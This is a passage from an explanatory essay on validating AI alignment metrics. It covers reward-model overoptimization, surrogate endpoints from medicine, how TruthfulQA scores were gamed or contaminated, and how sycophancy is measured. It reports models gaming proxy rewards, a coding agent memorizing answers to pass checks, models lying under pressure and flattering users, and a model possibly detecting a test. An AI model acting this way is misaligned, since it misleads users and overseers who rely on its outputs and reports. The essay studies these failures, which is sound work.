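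Selection alone can also do harm if the metric's errors are sometimes enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. By their rule of thumb for such errors, choosing fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99. If the errors are normally distributed, their rough formula puts the limit at about one in 50 billion. This danger mainly concerns open-ended scores, because a score with a maximum, such as a politeness score that stops at 100%, can't contain unlimited errors.

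### Overoptimizing a reward model

Reward models give open-ended scores. Developers train them to predict which of two replies a person will prefer, then train an assistant to produce replies that score highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when an assistant is optimized too heavily for those scores.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements it needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the study used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ replies and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.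 In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to write replies that the proxy scores highly. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the original one. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score $G$ followed

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

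where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.2, for example, the peak would come at 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. Beyond that, a more thorough search finds worse replies.

The decline matters because the simple model with normal errors can't produce one. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which replies drift away from the kind the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they held up better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

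The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a proper test. The researchers proposed it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. But the experiment covers only the gap between a proxy and its gold model, not the gap between the labels and what people want, and the researchers warned that reward models may share errors. They also judged their GPT-3-era models too weak for adversarial strategies, an assumption that is not safe to make about the models of 2026.

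### What later work adds

Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference data, and used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of replies did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

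Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward has a ceiling:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pN)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible replies, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $N$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the chance that a given reply is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the ceiling, however a developer uses the data. More data raises it slowly; leaving $p$ aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the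 variance.

Overoptimization doesn't always lower the true reward, so an analyst who looks only for a decline can miss it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

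Results differ on whether stronger models make overoptimization worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy carrying only limited information about the true goal can be useful when a weak enough agent pursues it, but that a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. Both policies were small, so this finding is weak evidence about today's models, and the proof concerns an idealized agent. Repeating the test for each new generation of models is safer than assuming an old result still applies.

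### A before-and-after design

Researchers who use a gold model in an experiment can measure the true reward directly. Alignment metrics have no gold model, so the nearest substitute is a second measure of the same requirement that nobody has optimized, taken before and after the intervention. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* describes a similar comparison in schools, where dramatic gains on some American states' high-stakes tests did not seem to carry over to lower-stakes ones. That gap could partly reflect pupils trying less hard when little is at stake, which is a reason to take both measurements under the same conditions.

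Suppose the company releases a new assistant after general training and a course of politeness training. General training alone may raise the score, since Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores rise with capability. The company therefore keeps a comparison copy that received only the general training. Then it tests all three versions on the original messages and on new kinds of message, such as complaint letters and transcribed phone calls. Finally, readers who don't know which version wrote a reply judge whether it treats the customer with contempt. The results, all invented, look like this:

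| | Old assistant | General training only | General and politeness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness score, original messages | 80% | 86% | 99% |
| Politeness score, new kinds of message | 78% | 84% | 91% |
| Replies that readers judged free of contempt | 70% | 76% | 73% |

Compared with general training alone, the politeness training added 13 points on the original messages and 7 on the new ones, so nearly half of its effect depended on the messages being of a familiar kind. On the readers' judgments, it scored 3 points lower than general training alone. If each percentage comes from a separate set of 500 replies, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −8 to +2 points. The company can't conclude that the politeness training did harm, but if it had predicted a gain of at least 5 points on the readers' measure, it should now abandon that claim. Without the comparison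 copy, the rise from 70% to 73% on that measure would have looked like modest progress.

The company has to choose the prediction and the second measure before it sees any results, because the choice of tests can decide the answer. Dehghani and colleagues took the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and ranked more than 55 models on every set of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set.

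New items are a limited check because they can reveal memorized answers but not faults in the grader. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had agents write programs for a task on Quran recitation data. Initially, one agent, Codex, produced final programs that contained between 19 and 41 memorized verse identifiers. The researchers then held back 40% of the data, removed the expected answers from the error reports, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs more strictly. The memorized identifiers disappeared, and although Codex still tuned its programs to the visible data, this no longer did any harm. Because the researchers made all four changes together, the effect of each is unknown. New messages would likewise expose an assistant that had memorized replies, but the same grader would still give a high score to a contemptuous reply that begins with thanks.

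For that reason, the second measure should have different weaknesses from the metric, which requires at least a different grader. It must also be able to detect an improvement. Otherwise, its failure to rise is not evidence that nothing improved. The company could check this in advance by mixing in replies written to be respectful and replies written to be contemptuous, and seeing whether the readers can tell them apart. It should also keep the results from the people who choose training methods, because once they pick the version the readers rate best, the readers' judgments become an optimization target too.

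Another control separates the effect of the information in a score from the side effects of extra training. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shuffled a proxy's scores among the items, which kept their overall distribution but removed their connection to quality, and the gain fell to about zero. The company could train another copy on shuffled politeness scores. If readers approved of that copy as much as the one trained on the real scores, the information in the scores had contributed nothing.

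The same design works for methods that raise TruthfulQA scores and for training against sycophancy, if someone can find a second measure close to the requirement.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades because patients' final outcomes can take years to appear. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and hope that a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts the drug's effect on health.

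The best-known failure involved irregular heartbeats. People who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra beats, and certain drugs suppressed those beats. According to NIH, the US government's medical research agency, many doctors thought a trial would be unethical because the drugs so obviously worked. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway, first giving 2,309 patients one of three drugs. It then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular beats had subsided to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

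According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients (7.7%) taking encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 (3.0%) taking a placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

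The drugs had suppressed irregular beats, the surrogate measure, in every patient in the comparison. Those beats were linked to death in untreated patients, but doctors could not use that link to predict what would happen when they suppressed the beats with these drugs. Similarly, a correlation between a politeness score and respect across existing assistants does not show whether training an assistant to raise its score will make it more respectful.

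In the year of the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice set out in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) what he called a "rather restrictive" criterion. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give his conditions formally. The surrogate $S$ has to predict the true endpoint $T$, an effect on $S$ has to bring a corresponding effect on $T$, and $S$ has to capture everything about the treatment $Z$ that matters for $T$. Prentice wrote the last condition for the rate at which patients reach the endpoint, but its general form is

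$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict their outcome. In CAST, it helped a great deal. For a metric, $S$ is the score, $T$ is the requirement, and $Z$ is whether a developer trained toward the score. The condition then requires trained and untrained assistants with the same score to be equally respectful. The simple model above violates it, since at a score of 3 the expected $R$ was 1.5 for untrained assistants and 0.5 for trained ones.

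Few surrogates meet this standard in full, and showing that one does is difficult. A common version requires that the treatment's effect on the true endpoint become statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applied this version to multiple sclerosis. A small study can meet the requirement because it has too little statistical power to detect a remaining effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

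Later methods measure how good a surrogate is. Weir and Taylor describe two versions of $R^2$, the share of variation in one quantity that another explains. The individual version measures how consistently patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. The trial-level version measures how consistently treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome, and it needs data from many trials. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which doctors can infer some effect on the outcome.

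The trial-level question is the one that bears on optimizing a metric. To answer it, an analyst would collect many training interventions, record how much each changed the score and the second measure, and test whether the change in the score predicts the change in the second measure. This would also show how many points a developer must add to the score before customers are likely to notice a difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to language-model systems, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) borrows surrogate outcomes and staged phases from clinical trials.

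### Where the medical analogy fails

CAST could settle its question because researchers could count deaths. Alignment often has no final outcome that people can observe. A company can find out whether customers felt insulted, but Cotra's worry about sycophancy concerned models that deceive people about things those people cannot check. There, the second measure is also a surrogate, and a model may satisfy both measures without meeting the requirement. The before-and-after design is therefore more reliable for showing that a metric has failed than for confirming that it still works.

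Training is also less uniform than drug treatment. Every patient on flecainide took the same compound, but two rounds of "politeness training" may use different data and methods, so a result for one may not hold for the other. A drug trial can randomize hundreds of patients, while a developer may be able to afford only a few training runs. Unlike a patient's heart, an AI model might also detect that it is part of a trial.

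Testers can partly make up for a missing outcome by building cases in which they know something that the model's usual evaluators don't. They might show a financial assistant an investment that looks excellent to customers but that the testers designed to fail, and see whether it warns the customers. This test has a definite right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves the same way when nobody knows the answer, which is the situation Cotra feared.

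## Case: TruthfulQA, from repeated misconceptions to general accuracy

Lin and colleagues worried that language models would tell people falsehoods of any kind, but they built TruthfulQA to test only for misconceptions that people often repeat in writing. Five years later, many papers present the TruthfulQA score as a measure of factual accuracy. The test's format, how papers describe it, and the training that raised the scores have all changed, and each needs a separate check.

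Nobody appears to have published a systematic citation study of TruthfulQA. The descriptions below are hand-picked from prominent papers, leaderboards and recent evaluations, so they show that a description was in use by a certain date, but not how common it was.

### What later papers call it

The best-known early descriptions of models tested on TruthfulQA come from OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) describes models that search the web before answering. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's preferences. OpenAI used TruthfulQA again in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) and *Llama 2* (2023) introduced two families of open models.

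| Date | Source | Words about TruthfulQA | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | *WebGPT* | Questions "answered falsely by some humans due to a false belief or misconception" | Written answers, which people judged |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Together with a second test, "only captures a small part" of truthfulness | Written answers, which people judged |
| February 2023 | *LLaMA* | "its ability to identify when a claim is true" | Written answers, which trained models judged |
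| March 2023 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | "separate fact from an adversarially-selected set of incorrect statements" | Multiple choice |
| July 2023 | *Llama 2* | "reliable outputs that agree with factuality and common sense" | Written answers |

The *LLaMA* paper repeats the original paper's statement that TruthfulQA "aims to measure the truthfulness of a model", but defines truthfulness as the ability to identify true claims. A model that declines every question shows no such ability, yet it counts as perfectly truthful under the original definition. Meta was therefore describing a different attribute, although it still used written answers. In the GPT-4 report, the test itself changed. GPT-4 had to choose among listed answers, and OpenAI's phrase describes that task accurately.

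*Llama 2* contains both the old description and a broader one. It defines truthfulness by whether a model produces "known falsehoods due to misconceptions or false beliefs", then refers to factuality and common sense in the next sentence.

Recent papers also often give TruthfulQA a broad label, such as factuality, but describe its questions more narrowly. *HalluLens* (2025) calls it one of the most cited benchmarks for "evaluating the factuality in LLMs", then explains that it covers commonly misunderstood questions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to evaluate "factuality", then mentions misconceptions and myths. *TriEval* (2026) calls it "one of the most reliable benchmarks for factual accuracy" on the grounds that its questions draw on misconceptions. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) pairs it with SimpleQA, a set of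 plain factual questions, to assess "factual reliability", but doesn't mention misconceptions when describing the dataset.

Some papers are more careful. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) explains imitative falsehoods correctly and treats the idea that such tests are a "reliable proxy for general factuality" as an underlying assumption. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) has a language model judge whether each written answer repeats a common misconception, which is close to the benchmark's original aim.

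A coder who read only the first descriptive phrase in these papers would mark most of them as broader than the requirement statement's account of the test, but the next sentence often gives the original aim. In this series, the heading has broadened more than the definition. The heading had already broadened by early 2023, so the later papers don't show a steady trend.

Leaderboards rarely define what TruthfulQA measures, so readers have to infer it from the category. Hugging Face's *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* lists TruthfulQA under closed-book question answering, next to the trivia set TriviaQA. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a database entry with results for 150 models, puts it under "Knowledge". This is an odd place for it, since Lin and colleagues chose misconceptions partly because they thought benchmarks like TriviaQA were unlikely to cover them.

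Those 150 results come from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, ranked open models by their average score on TruthfulQA and other tests. In *I broke TruthQA by accident, should it be counted in the avg?*, a user named Henk717 reported that a model trained only on messages from a Discord chat server had beaten Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama on TruthfulQA. The model could only produce broken sentences about KoboldAI, a piece of software. A Hugging Face staff member replied that the correct answers were unevenly distributed among the labels, so a model that tended to pick one or two labels could do well. One anecdote proves little about ordinary models, but it shows that a system with almost no knowledge could score high. In 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests, including TruthfulQA, with ones that, according to *Challenging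 Human-Level Models*, were meant to be more difficult and harder to game.

### From written answers to multiple choice

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version began as a supplement to the written task, and its options were the reference answers that graders used to check written replies. Lin and colleagues computed how likely the model was to write each option after the question, one option at a time, without listing the options in the prompt.

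There are two main scores. For MC1, each question has one correct option, and the model earns a point if it gives that option the highest probability. For MC2 there may be several correct options, and the score is the share of probability that falls on them:

$$\text{MC2}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in T_q} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T_q \cup F_q} P(a \mid q)},$$

where $T_q$ and $F_q$ are the true and false options for question $q$, and $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model answers $a$.

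*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes MC2 differently from the original rule, as the proportion of questions on which the true options together receive more probability than the false ones. A model that put 60% of its probability on the true options on every question would score 60% under the original rule and 100% under this one.

Many researchers now show the model all the options and ask it for a letter or number. One practical reason, according to *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024), is that companies such as OpenAI no longer supply the probabilities used by the original scoring rule. The paper adds that this rule probably penalizes long options, since a longer text has a lower total probability. But a model that sees the whole list can compare the options, which were not written with that in mind. They deliberately include paraphrases so that graders would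 recognize a reply however it was worded.

The larger problem is that the requirement concerns what a system tells people. A model may pick the right option about broken mirrors and still bring up seven years of bad luck when a user asks about one in conversation. Multiple choice also doesn't let the model say that it doesn't know, which TruthfulQA counted as truthful. In 2021, larger models did worse on both multiple choice and generation. But no model then did significantly better than random guessing on multiple choice, so that shared trend is poor evidence that the two tasks agree for models that now score far above chance.

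The example question in *TriEval* shows how the multiple-choice format can turn a test of repeated misconceptions into one of general knowledge. The question is what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, and the options are that it discovered the Higgs boson, launched the first satellite, invented the World Wide Web or achieved nuclear fusion. None of the three wrong answers is a popular myth about that year, so the question is ordinary trivia. All three models in the evaluation answered it correctly.

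The grading of written answers has changed too. The founding paper offered GPT-judge, a small GPT-3 model trained on human verdicts, as a substitute for human graders. For most models it had not seen, GPT-judge agreed with people on 90–96% of answers. *TruthFlow* (2025) used GPT-4 as the judge instead, explaining that OpenAI had shut down the original GPT-3 models. A written-answer score from 2022 may therefore differ from one from 2025 because the judge changed.

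*Listen to the Layers* defines the combined score as the product of truthfulness and informativeness, and says that this represents the percentage of answers that are both. That is correct if researchers multiply the two scores for each answer and then average the results, but multiplying the two overall percentages can give a badly wrong figure. For example, the best model in 2021 was truthful on 58.1% of questions and informative on 63.3%. Those percentages multiply to 37%, but only 21.4% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative.

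### Passing without seeing the question

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions.

The tree has two rules. The first discards any option that implies another. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so the tree discards it. If that option were correct, both would be, and MC1 allows only one correct answer. The second rule picks the odd one out, because several false options are often versions of the same myth. For each question, the tree applies whichever rule leaves fewer options and guesses among those.

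Turner got the 79.6% by working through 256 questions himself. Random guessing would score 22.4% on them. When he had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules, again without seeing the questions, it scored about two thirds. GPT-4, which did see the questions, scored about 60% at its release. Turner credits Alex Cloud with pointing out a logical flaw in how he originally applied the first rule, so 79.6% may be a little high.

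This proves that a model could earn a high score without the knowledge the score should reflect, but not that any model had done so. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a binary version, in which each question has one correct answer and one false one. They chose the false answer by hand to state the misconception, and kept it similar in format and length to the correct one where they could. With only two options, a model can't pick the odd one out or eliminate answers that paraphrase each other.

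They also compared models on the old and new versions. Scores on the two correlated closely, which suggests that past rankings are mostly sound. They were also reassured that nearly all models did better on the binary version, reasoning that if the extra options had given useful hints, capable models should have done better with more options. This argument is weak, because guessing is much easier with two options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% on the binary version and 61% on MC1. Even if hints doubled its success at guessing on MC1, it would reach only about 72%.

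The binary version also has surface cues to the correct answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. On the 790 pairs in the binary version, it labelled 68.9% of answers correctly without the questions, where chance is 50%. Removing the negation count, the most important feature, lowered accuracy to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues also report an earlier result in which a small language model, trained to choose between the answers without the question, reached 83%.

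Neither number measures only cheating. The correct answer to a question about a myth often does begin with "no". A reader can also tell that "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is false without seeing the question, so part of the 83% probably reflects real knowledge.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the cues and kept 476, on which their classifier did little better than chance. This makes the test harder to pass by using the cues. It may also have made the test less typical of what TruthfulQA was created to measure, since the pairs that best fit that purpose, in which the truth flatly contradicts a popular belief, are also easy for the classifier.

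### Do larger models still do worse?

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between MC1 scores and general capability. The TruthfulQA paper had predicted nearly the opposite, that larger models would be less truthful if developers trained them only to imitate text.

The best published check is in *Llama 2*, which tests base models, before any training on human preferences, and reports the percentage of their written answers that are both truthful and informative.

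| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| MPT | 29% (7 billion parameters) | 35% (30 billion) |
| Falcon | 26% (7 billion) | 40% (40 billion) |
| Llama 1 | 27% (7 billion) | 49% (65 billion) |
| Llama 2 | 33% (7 billion) | 50% (70 billion) |

The prediction was about truthfulness alone, and larger models were already more informative in 2021, so a rise in the combined score doesn't directly refute it. But the two Meta papers together nearly refute it. *LLaMA* reports that the smallest Llama 1 model was truthful on 33% of questions. The largest gave answers that were both truthful and informative on 49%, so it must have been truthful on at least that many. These models were trained to imitate text, and the largest was clearly more truthful than the smallest.

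TruthfulQA's creators acknowledged in 2025 that scores now seem to improve with model size even in base models, though they were unsure how far this holds for written answers. This trend is hard to test in the leading models of 2026 because their developers rarely publish sizes or release base versions.

By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, a failed prediction counts against the interpretation of the score. The original explanation for why models repeat misconceptions may have been wrong, or the cause it identified may have weakened. A larger model may have learned which texts repeat a myth and which correct it, and may answer a plain question as the correcting texts do. Alternatively, the score may now mostly reflect knowledge, including some knowledge of TruthfulQA itself.

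TruthfulQA's creators argue that the test can be fair even though its scores correlate with capability. They say a good score takes both background knowledge and a disposition to tell the truth, so if every developer trained the disposition well, most of the remaining differences between models would come from knowledge. They also point out that base models score well below chat models with similar results on capability tests. This is useful evidence that scores depend on more than capability, but it doesn't show what the chat models' additional training changed.

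### What raised the scores

At least some of the early gain seems to have been real. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and the result was about as strong on the questions that had not been filtered against GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT also made things up less often, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is roughly the before-and-after evidence one would want, though one small model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA after the training.

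The evidence for GPT-4 is less clear. Its base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after training on human preferences. OpenAI stated in a footnote that it had not checked the data from that stage for TruthfulQA questions.

To test the effect of TruthfulQA's questions being public, Haimes and colleagues wrote new ones. They imitated the unfiltered questions in the "Misconceptions" category, without help from language models, and revised the set until it passed four checks. In one check, people tried to pick the new question out of three and succeeded 31% of the time, about what chance would give. In another, three older models scored about the same on both sets, although with margins of up to eight points for two of them.

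Some of the 20 later models did better on the public questions, by as much as 16 percentage points. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the open model Mistral 7B. Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers game evaluations, but questions can also leak into training data by accident. The gaps are for one category in a multiple-choice format, so they can't simply be subtracted from a model's full TruthfulQA score, but they show that part of some models' scores came from exposure to the questions.

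*The Moving Target*, the July 2026 audit of four lines of open chat models, found that MC1 scores fell by an average of 3.1 points per release. If developers were steadily training toward the test, one might expect scores to rise with each release. However, the average covers eight changes and depends heavily on one of them, a fall from 51.3% to 24.7% between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Without that change, the average would be a rise of 0.3 points.

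A score of 24.7% is also suspiciously close to what random guessing would produce. The audit cut replies off at 64 tokens (short pieces of text) and took the first or last option letter it found, so it may have misread some of Qwen2.5's replies. It used 200 questions and tested no model above 12 billion parameters. The audit supports retesting each new release instead of relying on an old score, but it provides almost no evidence about whether models are becoming less truthful.

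### Steering a model toward "truth"

Kenneth Li and colleagues raised the score more directly in 2023 with a method they called inference-time intervention, which changes a model's internal activity while the model answers, without changing its weights.

The researchers first ran a model on TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers attached. For each attention head, a component that passes information between words, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones by the head's activity. They then chose the heads where this worked best. While the model wrote a new answer, they pushed the activity of those heads in the "true" direction:

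$$x' = x + \alpha\sigma\theta,$$

where $x$ is a head's activity, $\theta$ the direction, $\sigma$ the usual spread of activity along it and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. For Alpaca, a small chat model, the truthfulness score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger push made answers more truthful but less helpful.

Li and colleagues suggested that a model may represent how likely a statement is to be true even when it outputs something false. If so, imitative falsehoods would come partly from how the model's output is selected, as TruthfulQA's creators supposed, rather than from missing knowledge. But Li and colleagues derived the direction from TruthfulQA's own answers. If true answers contain more negations, a classifier can learn to detect negation, and steering the model in that direction would make it contradict the question's premise, which is usually correct on a test about myths.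 Testing on held-out questions from the same dataset can't rule this out, because they would contain the same cue. The procedure also departs from the test's intended use. Its creators meant it for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that even a few examples in the prompt would make the results overstate truthfulness on real tasks.

Results on other datasets are therefore more informative. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) applied a classifier and steering directions learned from TruthfulQA, without relearning them, to TriviaQA and to Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Its method beat the unmodified model and inference-time intervention on both, and the paper concludes that it had found "general real-world truth features". The gains make it less likely that the method merely exploits negation. However, both datasets test general knowledge and were in multiple-choice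 form, so the gains are better evidence that the model became more accurate than that it stopped repeating myths to users.

### Honesty is a different question

A model that says a broken mirror brings bad luck may have absorbed the superstition, or it may "know" better and say it anyway. TruthfulQA marks the answer false in either case. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that measuring honesty would mean comparing what a model says with what it believes. They had no way to read its beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

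The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to make that comparison. Testers first put the model under pressure to say something false. For example, a company might instruct its assistant to reassure customers about a product, and a customer then asks whether the company has recalled it. The testers also ask the model the same question in neutral prompts and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief, it has lied. Accuracy is scored separately, by whether the belief matches the facts. A model that wrongly believes there was no recall, and says so, is inaccurate but honest.

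On MASK, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but still lied substantially under pressure, so a high TruthfulQA score is poor evidence of honesty. MASK can also miss dishonesty, because it infers a model's belief from another of the model's answers. A model that told the same lie in both settings would pass.

MASK doesn't replace TruthfulQA, because TruthfulQA wasn't created to measure honesty. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a model is no better off if the model was sincerely mistaken than if it was lying.

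### Which part of the requirement the scores still cover

Graded written answers still measure whether a model repeats familiar misconceptions in short replies to direct questions, which is the part of the requirement that TruthfulQA covered from the start. The evidence is weaker than it was because models may have seen the questions and some reference answers are out of date. Turner found that the answers to 19 of his 256 questions could depend on the date, including one about whether more than a fifth of Americans have passports. *HalluLens* also warns of wrong or outdated answers. When the test was new, two outside reviewers disagreed with 6–7% of the original reference answers, so small differences between high-scoring models mean very little.

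A multiple-choice score is evidence only that a model can distinguish an accepted answer from a false one when shown both. On the original version, even that conclusion requires checking for the shortcuts Turner found. Knowing the right answer helps a model avoid misleading people, but the score doesn't measure whether the model actually avoids misleading them.

Neither score measures general factual accuracy, even when it is reported under that heading. TruthfulQA uses questions that people get wrong, so they are a poor sample of the facts that users ask about. A model could avoid every misconception in the set and still invent a court case or a drug dose.

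## Case: sycophancy rates, one name for many behaviours

Dozens of tests now share the name "sycophancy", whereas TruthfulQA is a single dataset that has been described in several ways. Cotra used the word in 2021 for models that seek approval and so mislead their overseers, and Perez and colleagues used it in 2022 for models that repeat a user's opinion. By 2026 a "sycophancy rate" could also mean how often a model abandons a correct answer, comforts someone who has behaved badly, or sounds thrilled to be talking to the user.

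A word's meaning can change in this way without anyone altering a test, because people apply the same name, and the worry attached to it, to each new test. To interpret a rate, a reader has to know what the test counts and what baseline it uses.

### What each test counts

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, defined sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which is close to Cotra's meaning. They then measured four behaviours in five assistants:

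- Feedback: how much more favourably an assistant judges a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- Challenge: how often it apologizes for a correct answer, or abandons one, after the user says it doesn't look right.
- Answers: how much its accuracy changes when the user hints at an answer.
- Mimicry: how often it repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, counting only poems that it can attribute correctly when asked.

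The baseline is always the assistant's own behaviour without the pressure, so a model isn't counted as sycophantic for not knowing who wrote a poem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and a weak hint toward a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. Sharma and colleagues conceded that how far a model should defer to a user is "a nuanced question", and many later tests were run without an answer to it.

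In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues used the correct answer as the baseline and counted cases in which a model gave it up to agree with a user's error. They lowered the count by training on synthetic examples. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues studied models that matched a user's implied politics or gave flattering ratings because their training rewarded it. They compared this behaviour with what the training's designers had intended, since they regarded sycophancy as a mild form of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose.

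In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three assistants mathematical and medical questions and objected to their answers, either before or after the assistants gave them. The objections had four levels of strength, from a bare statement that the model was wrong to an argument with a made-up citation. *SycEval* compares whether the answer is correct before and after the objection.

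ELEPHANT, which Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced the same year, has no answer key. It tests for "social sycophancy", or excessive protection of the self-image users want. *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes ELEPHANT's material as including 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A language model marks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing. Another part retells 1,591 disputes from the other party's side and counts how often a model absolves both parties.

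ELEPHANT compares a model's advice with what people wrote in reply to the same requests. This is an odd baseline because strangers on the internet can be curt, so a model can be kinder than they are without being too kind. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing a model's verdict on a user's conduct with its verdict when the same post is about someone else.

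Katherine Atwell and colleagues (2025) proposed a Bayesian baseline. On their definition, a model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves toward a user's position further than a rational agent would on the same evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, $A$ and $B$, and the user asserts $B$. Writing $u$ for that assertion, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(B \mid u)}{P(A \mid u)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(u \mid B)}{P(u \mid A)}.$$

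In an invented case, the model starts out 80% sure of $A$, and such users are right 70% of the time. The odds on $B$ rise from 0.25 to about 0.58, so its probability should go from 20% to 37%, and the model should keep its answer. A model that moves to 60% has overshot by 23 points. But if the user is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, $B$ should reach 69%, and changing the answer is correct. The definition is precise but hard to apply, because in real conversations nobody knows how reliable the user is.

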